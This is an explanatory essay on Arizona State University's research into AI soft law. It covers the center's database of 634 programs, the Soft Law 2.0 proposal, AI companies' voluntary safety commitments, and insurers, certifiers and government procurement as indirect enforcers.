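# Incentives and indirect enforcement of AI soft law: the work of ASU's Center for Law, Science and Innovation

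## The ASU project and the problem of rules that no one must follow

Soft law consists of measures that set substantive expectations but that government cannot directly enforce, such as statements of principle, private standards, codes of conduct, professional guidelines, and certification programs. A standard example is the AI principles that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 countries, published in 2019. They set baseline expectations for managing AI, but no authority can fine anyone for ignoring them. Hard law is legislation and regulation that government can enforce, such as the European Union's AI Act. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament briefing on the law's timetable, explains that the law regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose.

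Most rules written for AI so far are soft, meaning that companies are free to ignore them. Since 2019, a group at Arizona State University (ASU) has studied why a company would comply anyway. Their answer, roughly, is that someone other than a regulator can often make it in a company's interest to comply.

The group is based at the Center for Law, Science and Innovation, part of ASU's law school. The center teaches, holds conferences and does research on the law of new technologies. ASU Law's *Center for Law, Science and Innovation* describes its mission as using law "to enable innovation for the betterment of society". Gary Marchant, its faculty director, spent years as a regulatory lawyer in Washington before he became a professor. He told the Carnegie Council (2021), an ethics institute, that every regulatory program he had worked on "had all kinds of flaws". Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez,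 a policy analyst by training, joined the center as its fellow in AI governance and did most of the work on its database. Lucille Tournas earned her law degree at ASU in 2018 and wrote with both men on the lessons of earlier technologies. Marchant has also helped write soft law, as chair of a working group on AI governance at the IEEE, the engineers' professional society and standards body.

### The pacing problem

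The case for soft law starts with the pacing problem, the tendency of technology to change faster than law and regulation can follow. Gutierrez explained in the Carnegie Council interview that a technology needs money and ideas, while a statute needs legislators to agree, an executive to sign it and the affected interests to be persuaded.

An agency also cannot regulate something until it can define and measure it. Marchant recalled a private meeting in the 2000s where US federal agencies discussed nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. Every agency expected to rely mainly on soft law, together with existing regulation, for about ten years, because new rules would need definitions and test methods that did not yet exist. More than ten years later, in *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (Carnegie Council, 2021), Marchant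 noted that the United States still had no hard law specific to nanotechnology.

Old statutes can also hinder new methods of regulation. The US Food and Drug Administration approves medical devices on the assumption that they will not change afterwards, but a machine-learning system that keeps learning does change. The agency explored a more flexible pre-certification program for software. *Regulating Machine Learning* (Marchant, 2023) reports that the agency dropped the idea in 2022 because it decided that its existing statute did not allow it.

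### Marchant's argument of 2019

*“Soft Law” Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Marchant, 2019), a short paper from January of that year, gives the reasoning behind the whole project. It responds to calls, including Elon Musk's, to regulate AI the way governments regulate food, drugs, aircraft and cars.

Marchant observed that AI spans many industries and agency jurisdictions, which makes a coordinated response difficult. It also raises issues beyond the health, safety and environmental risks that agencies usually handle. Some of these, such as technological unemployment, biased algorithms and the existential risk from a future superintelligence, were outside the remit of any existing agency. AI also develops faster than traditional regulation can manage. Marchant added that its risks and benefits were highly uncertain, and that competing governments were reluctant to hold it back. He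 concluded that there would be no comprehensive regulation of AI for some time, unless a disaster provoked drastic and poorly designed rules. Piecemeal rules were worth having, but soft law would have to fill most of the gap in the short term.

Some of these premises are more likely to last than others. A legislature can grant a missing remit and write a law that applies across industries. Pace is harder to fix, because a broad statute takes years to pass and then starts to go out of date. In 2019, though, few governments were attempting such legislation. Marchant could cite the European Commission, which had declined the year before to propose new rules for AI, and a House of Lords committee in Britain, which thought blanket AI-specific regulation inappropriate at that stage.

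The EU then changed course. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 and the Act appeared in July 2024, so the premise has failed as a claim about governments in general, although Marchant's hedge ("at least in the short term") partly allows for this. Much of the Act is not yet in operation. Duties to disclose AI interactions took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, but an amending regulation has postponed the duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, who thinks the Act overregulates, complains that the EU has only gained time. The Act will take full effect seven years after it was proposed, a strong example of the pacing problem Marchant describes.

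The forecast has held at the federal level in the United States. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI statute and has twice refused to stop the states from legislating, the first time by a Senate vote of 99 to 1 (Ropes & Gray, *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push*, 2026). *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) describes the latest attempt at a single national framework, a draft bill of June 2026 called the Great American AI Act. States have meanwhile passed their own laws, and the Federation of American Scientists counts California's SB 53 of 2025 among those filling the gap left by the lack of federal law. Marchant's recent *Private Standards as Liability Shields* starts from this situation, in which the federal government does not regulate AI and threatens the states that do.

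Soft law is no longer "the only game in town", as Marchant described it in 2019, and the case for it now depends more on what it adds to hard law than on the absence of hard law. Marchant was already prepared to make that case in 2021, when he told the Carnegie Council that he and Gutierrez were "not against" government regulation and expected it to grow incrementally. He also pointed out that the EU's own proposal relied on codes of conduct for lower-risk uses.

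### A second-best solution

Marchant called soft law a second-best solution and its unenforceability its "Achilles' heel", and he traced several other defects to that one. Only the "good guys" comply. Some organisations use a code to make it look as if they are dealing with a problem when they are not. The language is often too general for anyone to measure compliance, which he thought partly unavoidable because precise requirements are hard to write for a technology whose course is uncertain. Soft law also does little to reassure the public, which he regarded as an important secondary function of regulation. Some programs stall before they are finished. South Korea's government, for example, began a robot ethics charter in 2007, and twelve years later no final version had appeared online.

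He replied that others can apply the pressure that the state does not. This is indirect enforcement, which means pressure to comply that comes from someone other than a regulator applying the soft law itself. He named company boards and ethics committees, universities, certification bodies, business partners, insurers, grant-making agencies, journals, the Federal Trade Commission when it acts against deceptive business practices, and courts when they decide what counts as reasonable care.

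The reply addresses some of the defects better than others. An insurer can put pressure on a reluctant company if the company needs insurance, which partly addresses the problem of the "bad guys". But if a principle is too vague for anyone to check compliance, an insurer cannot check it either. The list was also largely a set of proposals in 2019. Marchant wrote that these bodies "could" act, and his precedent for private enforcers was how some insurers had treated nanotechnology.

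He also saw a problem in the number of programs, which overlap and may contradict one another. He and the ethicist Wendell Wallach had proposed a Governance Coordinating Committee that would, among other things, collect every significant program in one place and identify the gaps. He left open who would fund and staff it. The ASU project later did some of this collecting.

### The project and its publications

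The Charles Koch Foundation funded the work with two grants. Arizona State University lists $460,000 for *Advancing Soft Law Governance for Artificial Intelligence*, from September 2019 to June 2022, and $430,000 for *Soft Law Governance of Artificial Intelligence Phase 2*, from January 2023 to August 2024.

Gutierrez described the plan as a study of soft law past, present and future. For the past, the center held a workshop in Washington in January 2020 with 30 people from universities, companies and non-profits. They examined how soft law had worked in environmental policy, biotechnology, nanotechnology, and information and communication technology, according to the Center for Law, Science and Innovation's *Workshop on the Governance of AI through Soft Law* (2020). Case studies on these fields then filled a special issue of *Jurimetrics*, a law and technology journal. ASU News' *ASU experts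 produce special Jurimetrics issue on soft law* describes the issue as the first of the project's three stages. *Lessons for Artificial Intelligence from Historical Uses of Soft Law Governance* (Gutierrez, Marchant and Tournas, 2020) drew the conclusions for AI. Marchant told the Carnegie Council that the record was "really mixed", with some successes and many failures, and that programs tended to fail where a company did better by ignoring them.

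The part on the future came out in December 2021 as special issues of two IEEE journals. Gutierrez, Marchant and Michael (2021) introduced the special issue of the society's magazine, in which Tournas and her ASU colleague Diana Bowman wrote about insurance. *Access Volume 2, Issue 4, 2021* (Technology and Society, 2021) lists the contents of the companion issue, which has papers on professional societies, government procurement and certification. Together, the two issues cover much of Marchant's 2019 list.

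### What 634 programs contain

The project studied existing soft law through the database, which took about a year and a half to build, according to the Center for Law, Science and Innovation. Gutierrez and Marchant led the work, and ASU law students were among the researchers. They used a scoping review, which maps what exists in a field without trying to measure its effects. They included programs that met the definition of soft law, dealt with the governance or management of AI methods or applications, and had appeared by 31 December 2019. According to *Soft law 2.0*, the project's article for the OECD's AI site, the team described each program with 14 variables, such as its origin, its date and the kind of body behind it, and labelled its text using 93 themes and sub-themes.

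The search produced 634 programs from more than 60 countries and regions. They divide by type as follows.

| Type of program | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations and strategies | 344 | 54.3% |
| Principles | 158 | 24.9% |
| Standards | 60 | 9.5% |
| Professional guidelines or codes of conduct | 23 | 3.6% |
| Partnerships | 21 | 3.3% |
| Certification or voluntary programs | 16 | 2.5% |
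| Voluntary moratoriums or bans | 12 | 1.9% |

Nearly four in five are recommendations, strategies or principles, the forms to which Marchant's complaint about vague language most applies. About one in eight are standards or certification programs, which usually give an outsider something more definite to check.

Governments were the largest single source of soft law, initiating 36 percent of the programs, according to Gutierrez and Marchant in Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*. This surprised the researchers, since people tend to equate soft law with industry regulating itself. In the United States, governments acting alone produced 24 percent of programs and companies acting alone produced 23 percent. In Europe, the figures were 51 percent and just over 1 percent. About 90 percent of the programs dated from 2017 to 2019.

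The most important finding for compliance, which Marchant reported in his 2021 essay, is that about two-thirds of the programs had no public mechanism for ensuring they delivered what they promised. In *Transitioning From Ideas to Action*, he later cited a more exact figure from Gutierrez (2021), who found that 31 percent of the programs, or roughly 200 out of 634, disclosed some means of implementation or enforcement.

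The team counted only what organisations had made public, so a company with a working internal review that it never mentioned on its website would fall among the two-thirds. A program could also enter the 31 percent by mentioning a committee or a training course, even if the committee never changed a decision, and Marchant acknowledged that the mechanisms were not all equally effective. The search covered mainly English-language material, with machine translation for some of the rest, and stopped at the end of 2019. Gutierrez guessed in mid-2021 that another 200 programs might have appeared since, and the count also excludes later documents such as the 2023 AI risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The two-thirds figure is therefore good evidence about the first wave of AI soft law but much weaker evidence about what organisations publish now.

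Even so, the lack of disclosed mechanisms looks worse given the project's finding that some 82 percent of the programs aim to influence people outside the organisation that wrote them. Google's AI principles, written for Google's own staff, are an exception. Since 69 percent of the programs disclose no mechanism, at least half of all the programs must set out to change what outsiders do with AI without publicly explaining how.

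## Soft Law 2.0: reasons to comply and ways to carry it out

Most AI soft law came without any disclosed means of carrying it out. The ASU team responded with a proposal they named Soft Law 2.0, under which those who write a soft-law program should build in both incentives and implementation mechanisms from the start. The team presented the proposal in their 2021 OECD article, *Soft law 2.0*, and warned that a program without these parts may never take effect, or may come to look like a tool for "ethic-washing". Marchant and Gutierrez reused the name as the title of a 2023 article in the *Minnesota Journal of Law, Science & Technology*.

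An incentive makes it worthwhile for an organisation to comply. An implementation mechanism is what the organisation does to carry out the program, such as training its staff or hiring an outside auditor. According to Gutierrez, an organisation first has to see that compliance is in its interest, and then it creates mechanisms to turn the program's ideas into action. Indirect enforcement is outside pressure that can supply the incentive. For example, if an insurer covers only hospitals that test their diagnostic AI for errors, the insurer's condition is indirect enforcement, the insurance cover is the hospital's incentive, and the testing and its budget are mechanisms.

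The ASU authors often use "enforcement" for all of these. The OECD article lists staff training and budgets under the heading "Enforcement". In 2019 Marchant counted even a company's own ethics committee as indirect enforcement. In the Carnegie Council interview he called insurers, funders and journals "levers", a word the OECD article uses only for the tools an organisation uses itself. The project's 31 percent figure for programs with a disclosed mechanism therefore doesn't show how many of them rely on outside pressure.

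### Why an organisation would comply

The OECD article describes three incentives to comply with soft law. An organisation may comply to avoid stricter hard law, as video game publishers did when they created a rating system to keep the government out of their sector. It may need something that only compliant organisations can get, such as insurance, a grant or publication in a leading journal. Or it may care about its reputation, which certificates, rankings, labels and outside monitoring can raise or lower.

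Gutierrez grouped the reasons to comply differently in the Carnegie Council interview, drawing on the historical case studies he had summarised with Marchant and Tournas. In some successful programs, he said, a government sets expectations and organisations meet them because hard law will come if they don't. In others, an industry writes its own rules to avoid hard law, and he too cited the game ratings as an example. The remaining programs succeed through self-interest, in which he included reputation and protection against litigation.

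The two lists include nearly the same incentives. Gutierrez divided the threat of regulation by who writes the program and put everything else under self-interest, while the OECD article treats the threat as one incentive and separates resources from reputation. The OECD version is probably more useful to someone designing a program, because it shows whom to recruit, namely a gatekeeper such as an insurer, or a body that certifies or ranks. But it leaves out litigation, which matters a good deal in the United States.

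### A worked example

A company that looks only at money will comply if the benefits of compliance add up to more than its cost. In an invented example, a company that sells AI hiring software would have to spend $1.0m a year to comply with a private standard. Compliance would save it $0.3m a year on insurance. It would also gain $0.6m in expected profit, because compliance raises its chance of winning a customer worth $3m in profit from 40 to 60 percent. Its expected damages would fall by $0.2m, because the yearly chance of a $10m judgment drops from 5 to 3 percent. The benefits come to $1.1m, so the company complies and expects to be $0.1m better off.

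Now suppose that insurers exclude AI from their policies whatever the company does. The saving on insurance disappears, the benefits fall to $0.8m, and the company stops complying, even though buyers and courts behave exactly as before. (This holds the damages figure fixed. A company without cover pays its own judgments, so avoiding them might become worth more to it. That benefit would have to double, to $0.4m, before the company broke even.)

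No single benefit would cover the cost, which fits Marchant's advice in the interview that designers should combine the tools "as a package". The example also depends on each benefit being conditional on compliance, because a discount that an insurer gives to everyone is no reason to comply.

### The threat of regulation

The effect of threatened regulation is harder to quantify, partly because it falls on a whole industry. A game publisher that ignored the rating system would still have avoided a federal labelling law if enough of its competitors took part, whereas a researcher who ignores a journal's conditions loses their own publication. The threat therefore works best where an industry can make its members comply, and where companies believe that a law is coming but that good behaviour could prevent it.

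Marchant saw these conditions in autonomous vehicles, for which more than a dozen governments had published development guidelines. He argued in his 2021 essay for the Carnegie Council that soft law had a chance there because companies wanted to avoid formal regulation, which could be more expensive and restrictive.

A much harsher case arose in the United States in 2026. A June executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government would get access to the most advanced AI models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force the AI developer Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto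 AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) described the result as licensing in practice.

That description seems right if a company expects that it could lose a product launch by refusing to cooperate. In Gutierrez's account, organisations follow soft law because a statute may come later. Here the government already had a power and had just used it. That gives companies a strong incentive to take part, but it also makes the framework soft law mostly in name, and their participation is poor evidence about programs where the government holds no such power. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, and it is hard for a company to earn a reputation for meeting its terms if outsiders can't see them.

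### The grid of mechanisms

Once an organisation has a reason to comply, it has to decide how. The ASU team classified the mechanisms they found by whether they use the organisation's own resources or those of independent third parties. They also separated levers, the actions an organisation can take, from roles, the people or groups who carry out those actions. The grid below shows the team's categories, with an illustrative example in each cell.

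| | Internal | External |
|---|---|---|
| **Levers** | Staff training, procedures, commitments, indicators, budgets. *Example: a bank trains its analysts to test a lending model for bias.* | Third-party verification, leverage over partners. *Example: a carmaker requires its software suppliers to document their safety tests.* |
| **Roles** | Champions, units, committees, commitment from top executives. *Example: a hospital makes one senior doctor responsible for its AI policy.* | Committees. *Example: outside experts review a company's high-risk products twice a year.* |

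The boundaries between these categories are a little loose. Gutierrez and Marchant listed committees as levers in their Brookings article, while the OECD article lists them as roles. Third-party verification both helps an organisation carry out a program and, by producing a certificate, gives it a reputational reason to do so.

The grid lists options without ranking them. The team wrote that more experimentation and research could help determine which combination works best. Marchant reported in the interview that the team had found programs for the earlier technologies much less effective when the head of the organisation did not support them. An internal mechanism is easier to set up than an external one, but it gives an insurer or a buyer less to rely on.

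### What AI companies did with their promises

The large AI developers have made many voluntary commitments since the ASU database closed, and researchers have begun to score how well they keep them. In 2023 the White House obtained eight commitments from 15 companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft and reporting their limitations. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each company had met each one. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on about three-quarters and settled the rest with their co-authors.

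The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent and Apple lowest with 13 percent. Fourteen companies got full points for marking AI-generated audio and images, but in many cases this was because they made no models that produce either.

The pattern partly supports the ASU view of incentives. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attributed to market forces. Only Anthropic disclosed a program for detecting insider threats, and 11 companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. (The study gives the average for that commitment as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another. Its scores for individual companies fit the lower figure.) Secrecy may explain some of this, since companies have good reason not to describe their security in detail.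 It can't explain why half the companies scored zero on rewards for outsiders who report flaws, because such rewards work better when people know about them.

It is much less clear that the commitments changed what the companies did. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74 percent and the other companies 41 percent, but the members may already have been doing more of this work. The White House created no means of monitoring the commitments. The companies faced some threat of hard law, as they had agreed to keep their promises until regulation on the same issues took effect, but no comprehensive federal statute followed.

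At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies promised to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Twelve did so, and six other signatories did not. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve documents against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 percent, Cohere came last with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. (The researchers worked at SaferAI, which had helped to write the framework of the company in third place, G42.)

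The two studies used different standards, so these figures are not directly comparable with the much higher White House scores. Wang and colleagues measured companies against their own promises, whereas Stelling and colleagues used a standard they call aspirational. A fairer benchmark is what competitors already promise. A company that matched the best of the twelve frameworks on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median.

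The shortfall was largest in governance, where the median score was 20 percent and a company that copied the best provisions would score 75 percent. Much of the shortfall concerns what the ASU grid calls roles. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Other high-risk industries have long had both, so AI companies probably know how to create them but lack a sufficient reason to.

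Both studies rely on documents, which can mislead because a company may do more or less than it publishes. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a "model card" (the accompanying safety documentation), despite a commitment in its framework to share evaluation results. A draft of the framework had also contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber capabilities, and the final framework, published in August, no longer contained them.

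California's SB 53 may narrow the gap, since it allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. But it also discourages precise commitments, which now expose a company to more risk than vague ones. Most of the frameworks already use phrases like "may consider" for serious steps such as pausing development.

Anthropic's framework had been among the firmer ones. The version that Stelling and colleagues scored highest dated from May 2025. In February 2026 the company released a new version and dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Such a promise is hard to keep, because a company that pauses alone falls behind its competitors, and further behind as they speed up. It is also easy to withdraw, because the company needs nobody's permission. The ASU work counts the ease of amending soft law as one of its main advantages. That ease is useful when the technology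 changes, but it also allows a company to drop a commitment just as it begins to matter. The decision did some harm to Anthropic's reputation. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that the organisers of a public statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" had cited it.

### Objections

The most common complaint about AI soft law is ethics-washing, the use of ethical principles to look responsible and avoid regulation. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) cites Wagner's warning that companies treat ethics as the "easy" or "soft" option, and argues that protecting human rights cannot be left to soft law. Marchant listed ethics-washing among soft law's defects in 2019, and later told the Carnegie Council that a company that only announces its principles should not expect anyone to be satisfied. His response, Soft Law 2.0, adds mechanisms,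 outside pressure, and independent groups with an equal say in writing the rules.

Mechanisms alone won't ensure compliance, though, as the invented company shows. Suppose it could publish some principles and appoint a powerless committee for $0.1m a year, and buyers couldn't tell this from real compliance. It would still win the $0.6m in contracts and come out $0.5m ahead, compared with $0.1m for complying properly. If buyers insisted on competent outside verification, pretending would win no contracts and lose $0.1m, so proper compliance would again be the best choice. An incentive therefore only helps if whoever provides it can check what the company does.

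Another worry is that soft law takes up time and attention that should go into making hard law. The ASU project's own special issue includes *Artificial Intelligence and the Carousel of Soft Law*, by Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington. The carousel is an image of going round without getting anywhere. In the Carnegie Council interview, Wallach asked whether companies could use the illusion of soft law to thwart effective regulation, and Marchant agreed that they could exploit it.

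Gutierrez answered by citing the pacing problem, in which hard law is slow to arrive even when people want it. Soft law can also lead to hard law. Gutierrez, Marchant and Michael (2021) describe an article by Emile Loza de Siles about a voluntary US National Institute of Standards and Technology cybersecurity framework that laid the foundation for binding requirements at several federal agencies. SB 53 does something similar with the companies' safety frameworks.

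I think this answers only part of the worry, because avoiding hard law is one of the incentives the ASU team relies on. When an industry adopts a program to prevent a statute, and no statute follows, the industry has got what it wanted. Whether the public has lost anything depends on how well the program does what the statute would have done. Game ratings could plausibly replace a labelling law, since the law would have required only a label, but a list of AI principles is a much poorer substitute for a law with inspections and fines.

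In his 2021 essay, Marchant himself raised what may be the hardest problem, which is that following AI guidelines may mean giving up profit, "such as by not deploying ways to manipulate people". He wrote that guidelines work better when every company has a reason to follow them, for instance because they make its products compatible with others. An article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2021) similarly warned that the economic incentives to develop AI would probably overwhelm the goodwill behind purely voluntary arrangements.

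If the invented company earned $5m a year from a manipulative feature that the standard prohibited, compliance would cost it $6m for the same $1.1m in benefits. Cheaper insurance and a few more contracts would fall far short of that cost. Marchant accepted in the interview that some form of governance is necessary where private profit and the public good diverge, perhaps soft law until regulation arrives. For a practice that profitable, soft law would need a gatekeeper able to shut the company out of a large part of its market.

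## Insurers, buyers and other gatekeepers

A gatekeeper, such as an insurer or a journal, controls access to something an organisation needs. To enforce soft law, the gatekeeper has to make compliance a condition of access, check whether the organisation complies, and refuse access if it doesn't.

Suppose a group of hospitals wants the companies that sell it diagnostic AI to follow a private testing standard. A seller with plenty of other customers can ignore the hospitals. If the hospitals recommend the standard but award the contract on price, a seller that skips the tests can underbid one that runs them. If they take each seller's word for it, a seller that lies about following the standard can win the contract as easily as one that follows it. Once their doctors depend on one company's software, that company may doubt that the hospitals would ever stop buying it. Most of the actors on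 Marchant's 2019 list can overcome some of these problems, but for AI it is hard to find one that can overcome them all.

### Insurers as "quasi-regulators"

In *AI Insurance*, Tournas and Bowman (2021) argue that insurers can act as "quasi-regulators" of a new technology. An insurer can charge a careless company more or refuse to cover it, and a company that fears lawsuits may be unable to do business without cover. Insurers therefore influence how companies behave before any legislature has acted.

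Tournas and Bowman also noticed that insurance was absent from the 634 programs in the ASU database. They found this counterintuitive because insurers assess risk and often control access to a market. The absence is less odd given that the database holds published programs, while an insurer can set its expectations in application forms and policy terms. They count insurance as soft law in its own right, but an insurer can also enforce a standard that somebody else wrote.

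The main evidence comes from nanotechnology. Companies began selling products with nanomaterials in the early 2000s, when scientists knew little about how toxic the materials were or how people might be exposed to them. Insurers feared a repeat of asbestos, a useful material that led to mass litigation over lung disease. Munich Re, which insures other insurers, warned in 2002 that the unknowns could bring "a whole new dimension" of losses. Swiss Re argued in 2004 against presuming nanomaterials harmful, but recommended precaution. In reports published in 2007 and 2009, Lloyd's of London separated actual from perceived risk, called for more research funding, and stressed that risks vary among nanomaterials.

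Insurers mostly kept their existing policies, with some adjustments, but in 2010 Lexington Insurance, an AIG subsidiary, introduced the Lex NanoShield policy for businesses that mainly manufactured nanomaterials. By 2021 it no longer seemed to be on sale. Tournas and Bowman suggest that there was perhaps too little need for it, because nobody had publicly reported significant claims for harm to human health.

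The case shows that insurers took an early interest in a poorly understood technology and that at least one would cover it without a record of claims. It is much weaker evidence that insurers changed what manufacturers did. Marchant wrote in 2019 that some insurers had required risk management programs as a condition of cover for nanotechnology, but Tournas and Bowman don't describe such a condition or a company that changed its practices to meet one. The lack of claims doesn't show that insurers had this effect either, because the materials may have been fairly safe, manufacturers may have been careful for other reasons, or the harm may be slow to appear, as it was with asbestos.

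### What insurers did about AI

Tournas and Bowman expected firms such as AIG, Swiss Re and Lloyd's to shape AI using a growing body of claims data. That data has accumulated slowly. In October 2026 John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, spoke of "very limited claim activity to date" (Saini 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

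For years, ordinary business policies covered many AI losses because nothing in them excluded AI, an arrangement lawyers call "silent AI". Insurers have begun to end it. *Insurers retreat from AI cover*, in the Financial Times, reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley sought permission to limit their liability for AI agents and chatbots. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, a part of the data company Verisk that drafts standard policy wording in the United States, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) expects disputes over how broadly that phrase applies.

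Nobody seems to know how many insurers use the exclusions. In *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026), a lawyer and a Verisk executive both said interest was high but they couldn't yet say how widely insurers would adopt them. By October the exclusions were spreading and brokers were urging clients to check their policies, according to *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies* (Recamara, 2026). But *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) had reported in September that most insurers' policies still didn't mention AI.

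An exclusion that applies to every customer gives companies little reason to follow soft law, because complying won't restore their cover. In defence of exclusions, Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms, told Jergler that without them underwriters "might just walk away from the risk", which would leave a business with no liability cover at all. But Marsh says exclusions will be hard to apply, because AI is now so mixed up with ordinary business that nobody can isolate its part in causing a loss.

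The alternative is to price the risk and charge careful companies less, but the shortage of data makes this difficult. In the earlier example, complying reduced the hiring-software company's yearly chance of a large judgment from 5 to 3 percent. To detect a difference of that size by the usual statistical conventions, an insurer would need a year of records from about 1,500 companies that comply and another 1,500 that don't. Insurers can offer a discount with less data, as Lexington did, but they then have to rely on their own judgment.

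AI losses may also occur together. Lyons gives the example of a badly calibrated vision system that passes an entire defective production run, leading to thousands of identical claims instead of one. An insurer can absorb many unrelated accidents because most of its customers won't have one in the same year. That protection weakens if its customers all use the same model.

Some insurers sell AI cover. CFC added explicit AI cover to its intellectual property policy (Recamara, 2026, *CFC adds affirmative AI cover to its IP policy*), and Cowbell introduced a separate policy for small firms that use AI agents (Rosanes, 2026, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*). Such products promote compliance only if insurers attach conditions to the cover.

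### Cover tied to a standard

The closest match to what the ASU researchers had in mind comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). It wrote AIUC-1, a private standard for the security, safety and reliability of AI agents, and KPMG describes AIUC's business as certification, auditing and insurance. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, announced that it was the first company with an insurance policy backed by AIUC-1. Its agents went through 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories, with scenarios based on documented failures such as invented answers and prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model). Insurers use the test results in place of a claims history, which they lack for AI agents.

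On paper, this has every part of the gatekeeper's method. The agent has to pass the tests before the company gets insurance cover, and the tests produce evidence that a statement of principles doesn't. But ElevenLabs was announcing its own success and didn't report how many applicants fail, which would show how willing AIUC is to refuse them. There is also no record of losses yet to show that certified agents cause less harm. KPMG's own certified agent went through more than 900 tests. Aisha Tahirkheli, who oversees responsible AI at the firm, told CFO Dive that the certificate was "evidence of rigor" but didn't eliminate risk.

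Certifiers also have a conflict of interest, because they earn their fees from companies that want to pass. That gives them a reason to be lenient, while an insurer that pays for failures has a reason to be strict. A certificate deserves more trust if its issuer also bears a good part of the losses. According to Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, AIUC began to offer a joint assurance certification with the American accountants' professional body in October 2026. Accountants have long experience of auditing, but the companies they audit also pay them, so they have a similar conflict of interest.

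### Companies too large to need an insurer

Insurers have the least influence over the companies that build the most advanced models. OpenAI had secured cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Dey (2025), although one source put the figure much lower. All the sources agreed that the cover fell far short of the potential claims. OpenAI had considered setting aside investors' money, perhaps in a "captive", an insurer owned by the business it covers. An executive at the broker Aon said that the insurance industry lacked the capacity to cover model providers.

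Anthropic's position is similar. Its insurance didn't fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors, and its October 2026 prospectus warns that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). But the settlement equals only about 1 percent of the $131 billion the company had on hand (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). A company with that much money can pay for a very large mistake and doesn't need to accept an insurer's conditions.

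A company that pays for its own losses still has a reason to avoid them, but it has no outside insurer to check its work and refuse coverage. The financial incentive is also too weak for a disaster larger than the company's wealth, because the company can't lose more than it has.

*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer through which the leading AI companies would pool money, enforce standards and review one another's incidents. Members who pay for each other's accidents have good reason to insist on precautions, but a company that can pay for its own losses might see little reason to join and submit to its competitors' inspections. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) calls for government to help build an AI insurance market, mainly to speed up the use of AI. That goal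 is compatible with stricter safety conditions only where customers hold back because they fear a loss.

### Governments as customers

A government that can't pass an AI law can still influence AI through what it buys. To see how often soft law programs addressed this, Gutierrez searched the ASU database for the word "procurement" and found it in 44 of the 634 programs. He then classified 86 relevant statements by speaker, audience and purpose, and published the results in *Procurement as an AI Governance Change Agent* (The Regulatory Review, 2022).

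Governments alone made 48 percent of the statements, and governments together with other organisations made another 40 percent. About 72 percent were internal, meaning they addressed people within the issuing body's sphere of influence, while 22 percent addressed outsiders and 6 percent both. Each statement could have up to two purposes, so the shares below add up to more than 100 percent.

| Purpose of the statement | Share |
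|---|---|
| Improve procurement processes | 66% |
| Create soft law | 30% |
| Protect rights | 27% |
| Speed up technological development | 17% |

These are counts of statements, so they don't show whether any agency refused to buy a system. An instruction to a government's own buyers can affect every company that wants to sell to it, so the large internal share isn't necessarily a weakness. But a government could use much of the advice to buy well without asking vendors to behave better. Under the British guidelines, for example, agencies should keep testing a tool over its lifespan and avoid becoming locked in to one vendor.

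*Procurement as AI Governance* (Ben Dor and Coglianese, 2021) explains how an agency can turn an existing set of AI principles into specific metrics and write them into a purchasing contract. The contract then gives the agency a legal right to what the principles only recommended. The paper emphasizes access to information, because vendors often claim that their algorithms are trade secrets. Their 2022 article in The Regulatory Review, *The Procurement Path to AI Governance*, describes a Texas school district that decided which teachers to dismiss partly on scores from a private company's algorithm. The company refused to disclose its method, and a federal court let the teachers' due process claim go to trial. A limited waiver of trade secrecy in the original contract would have let the district explain the scores.

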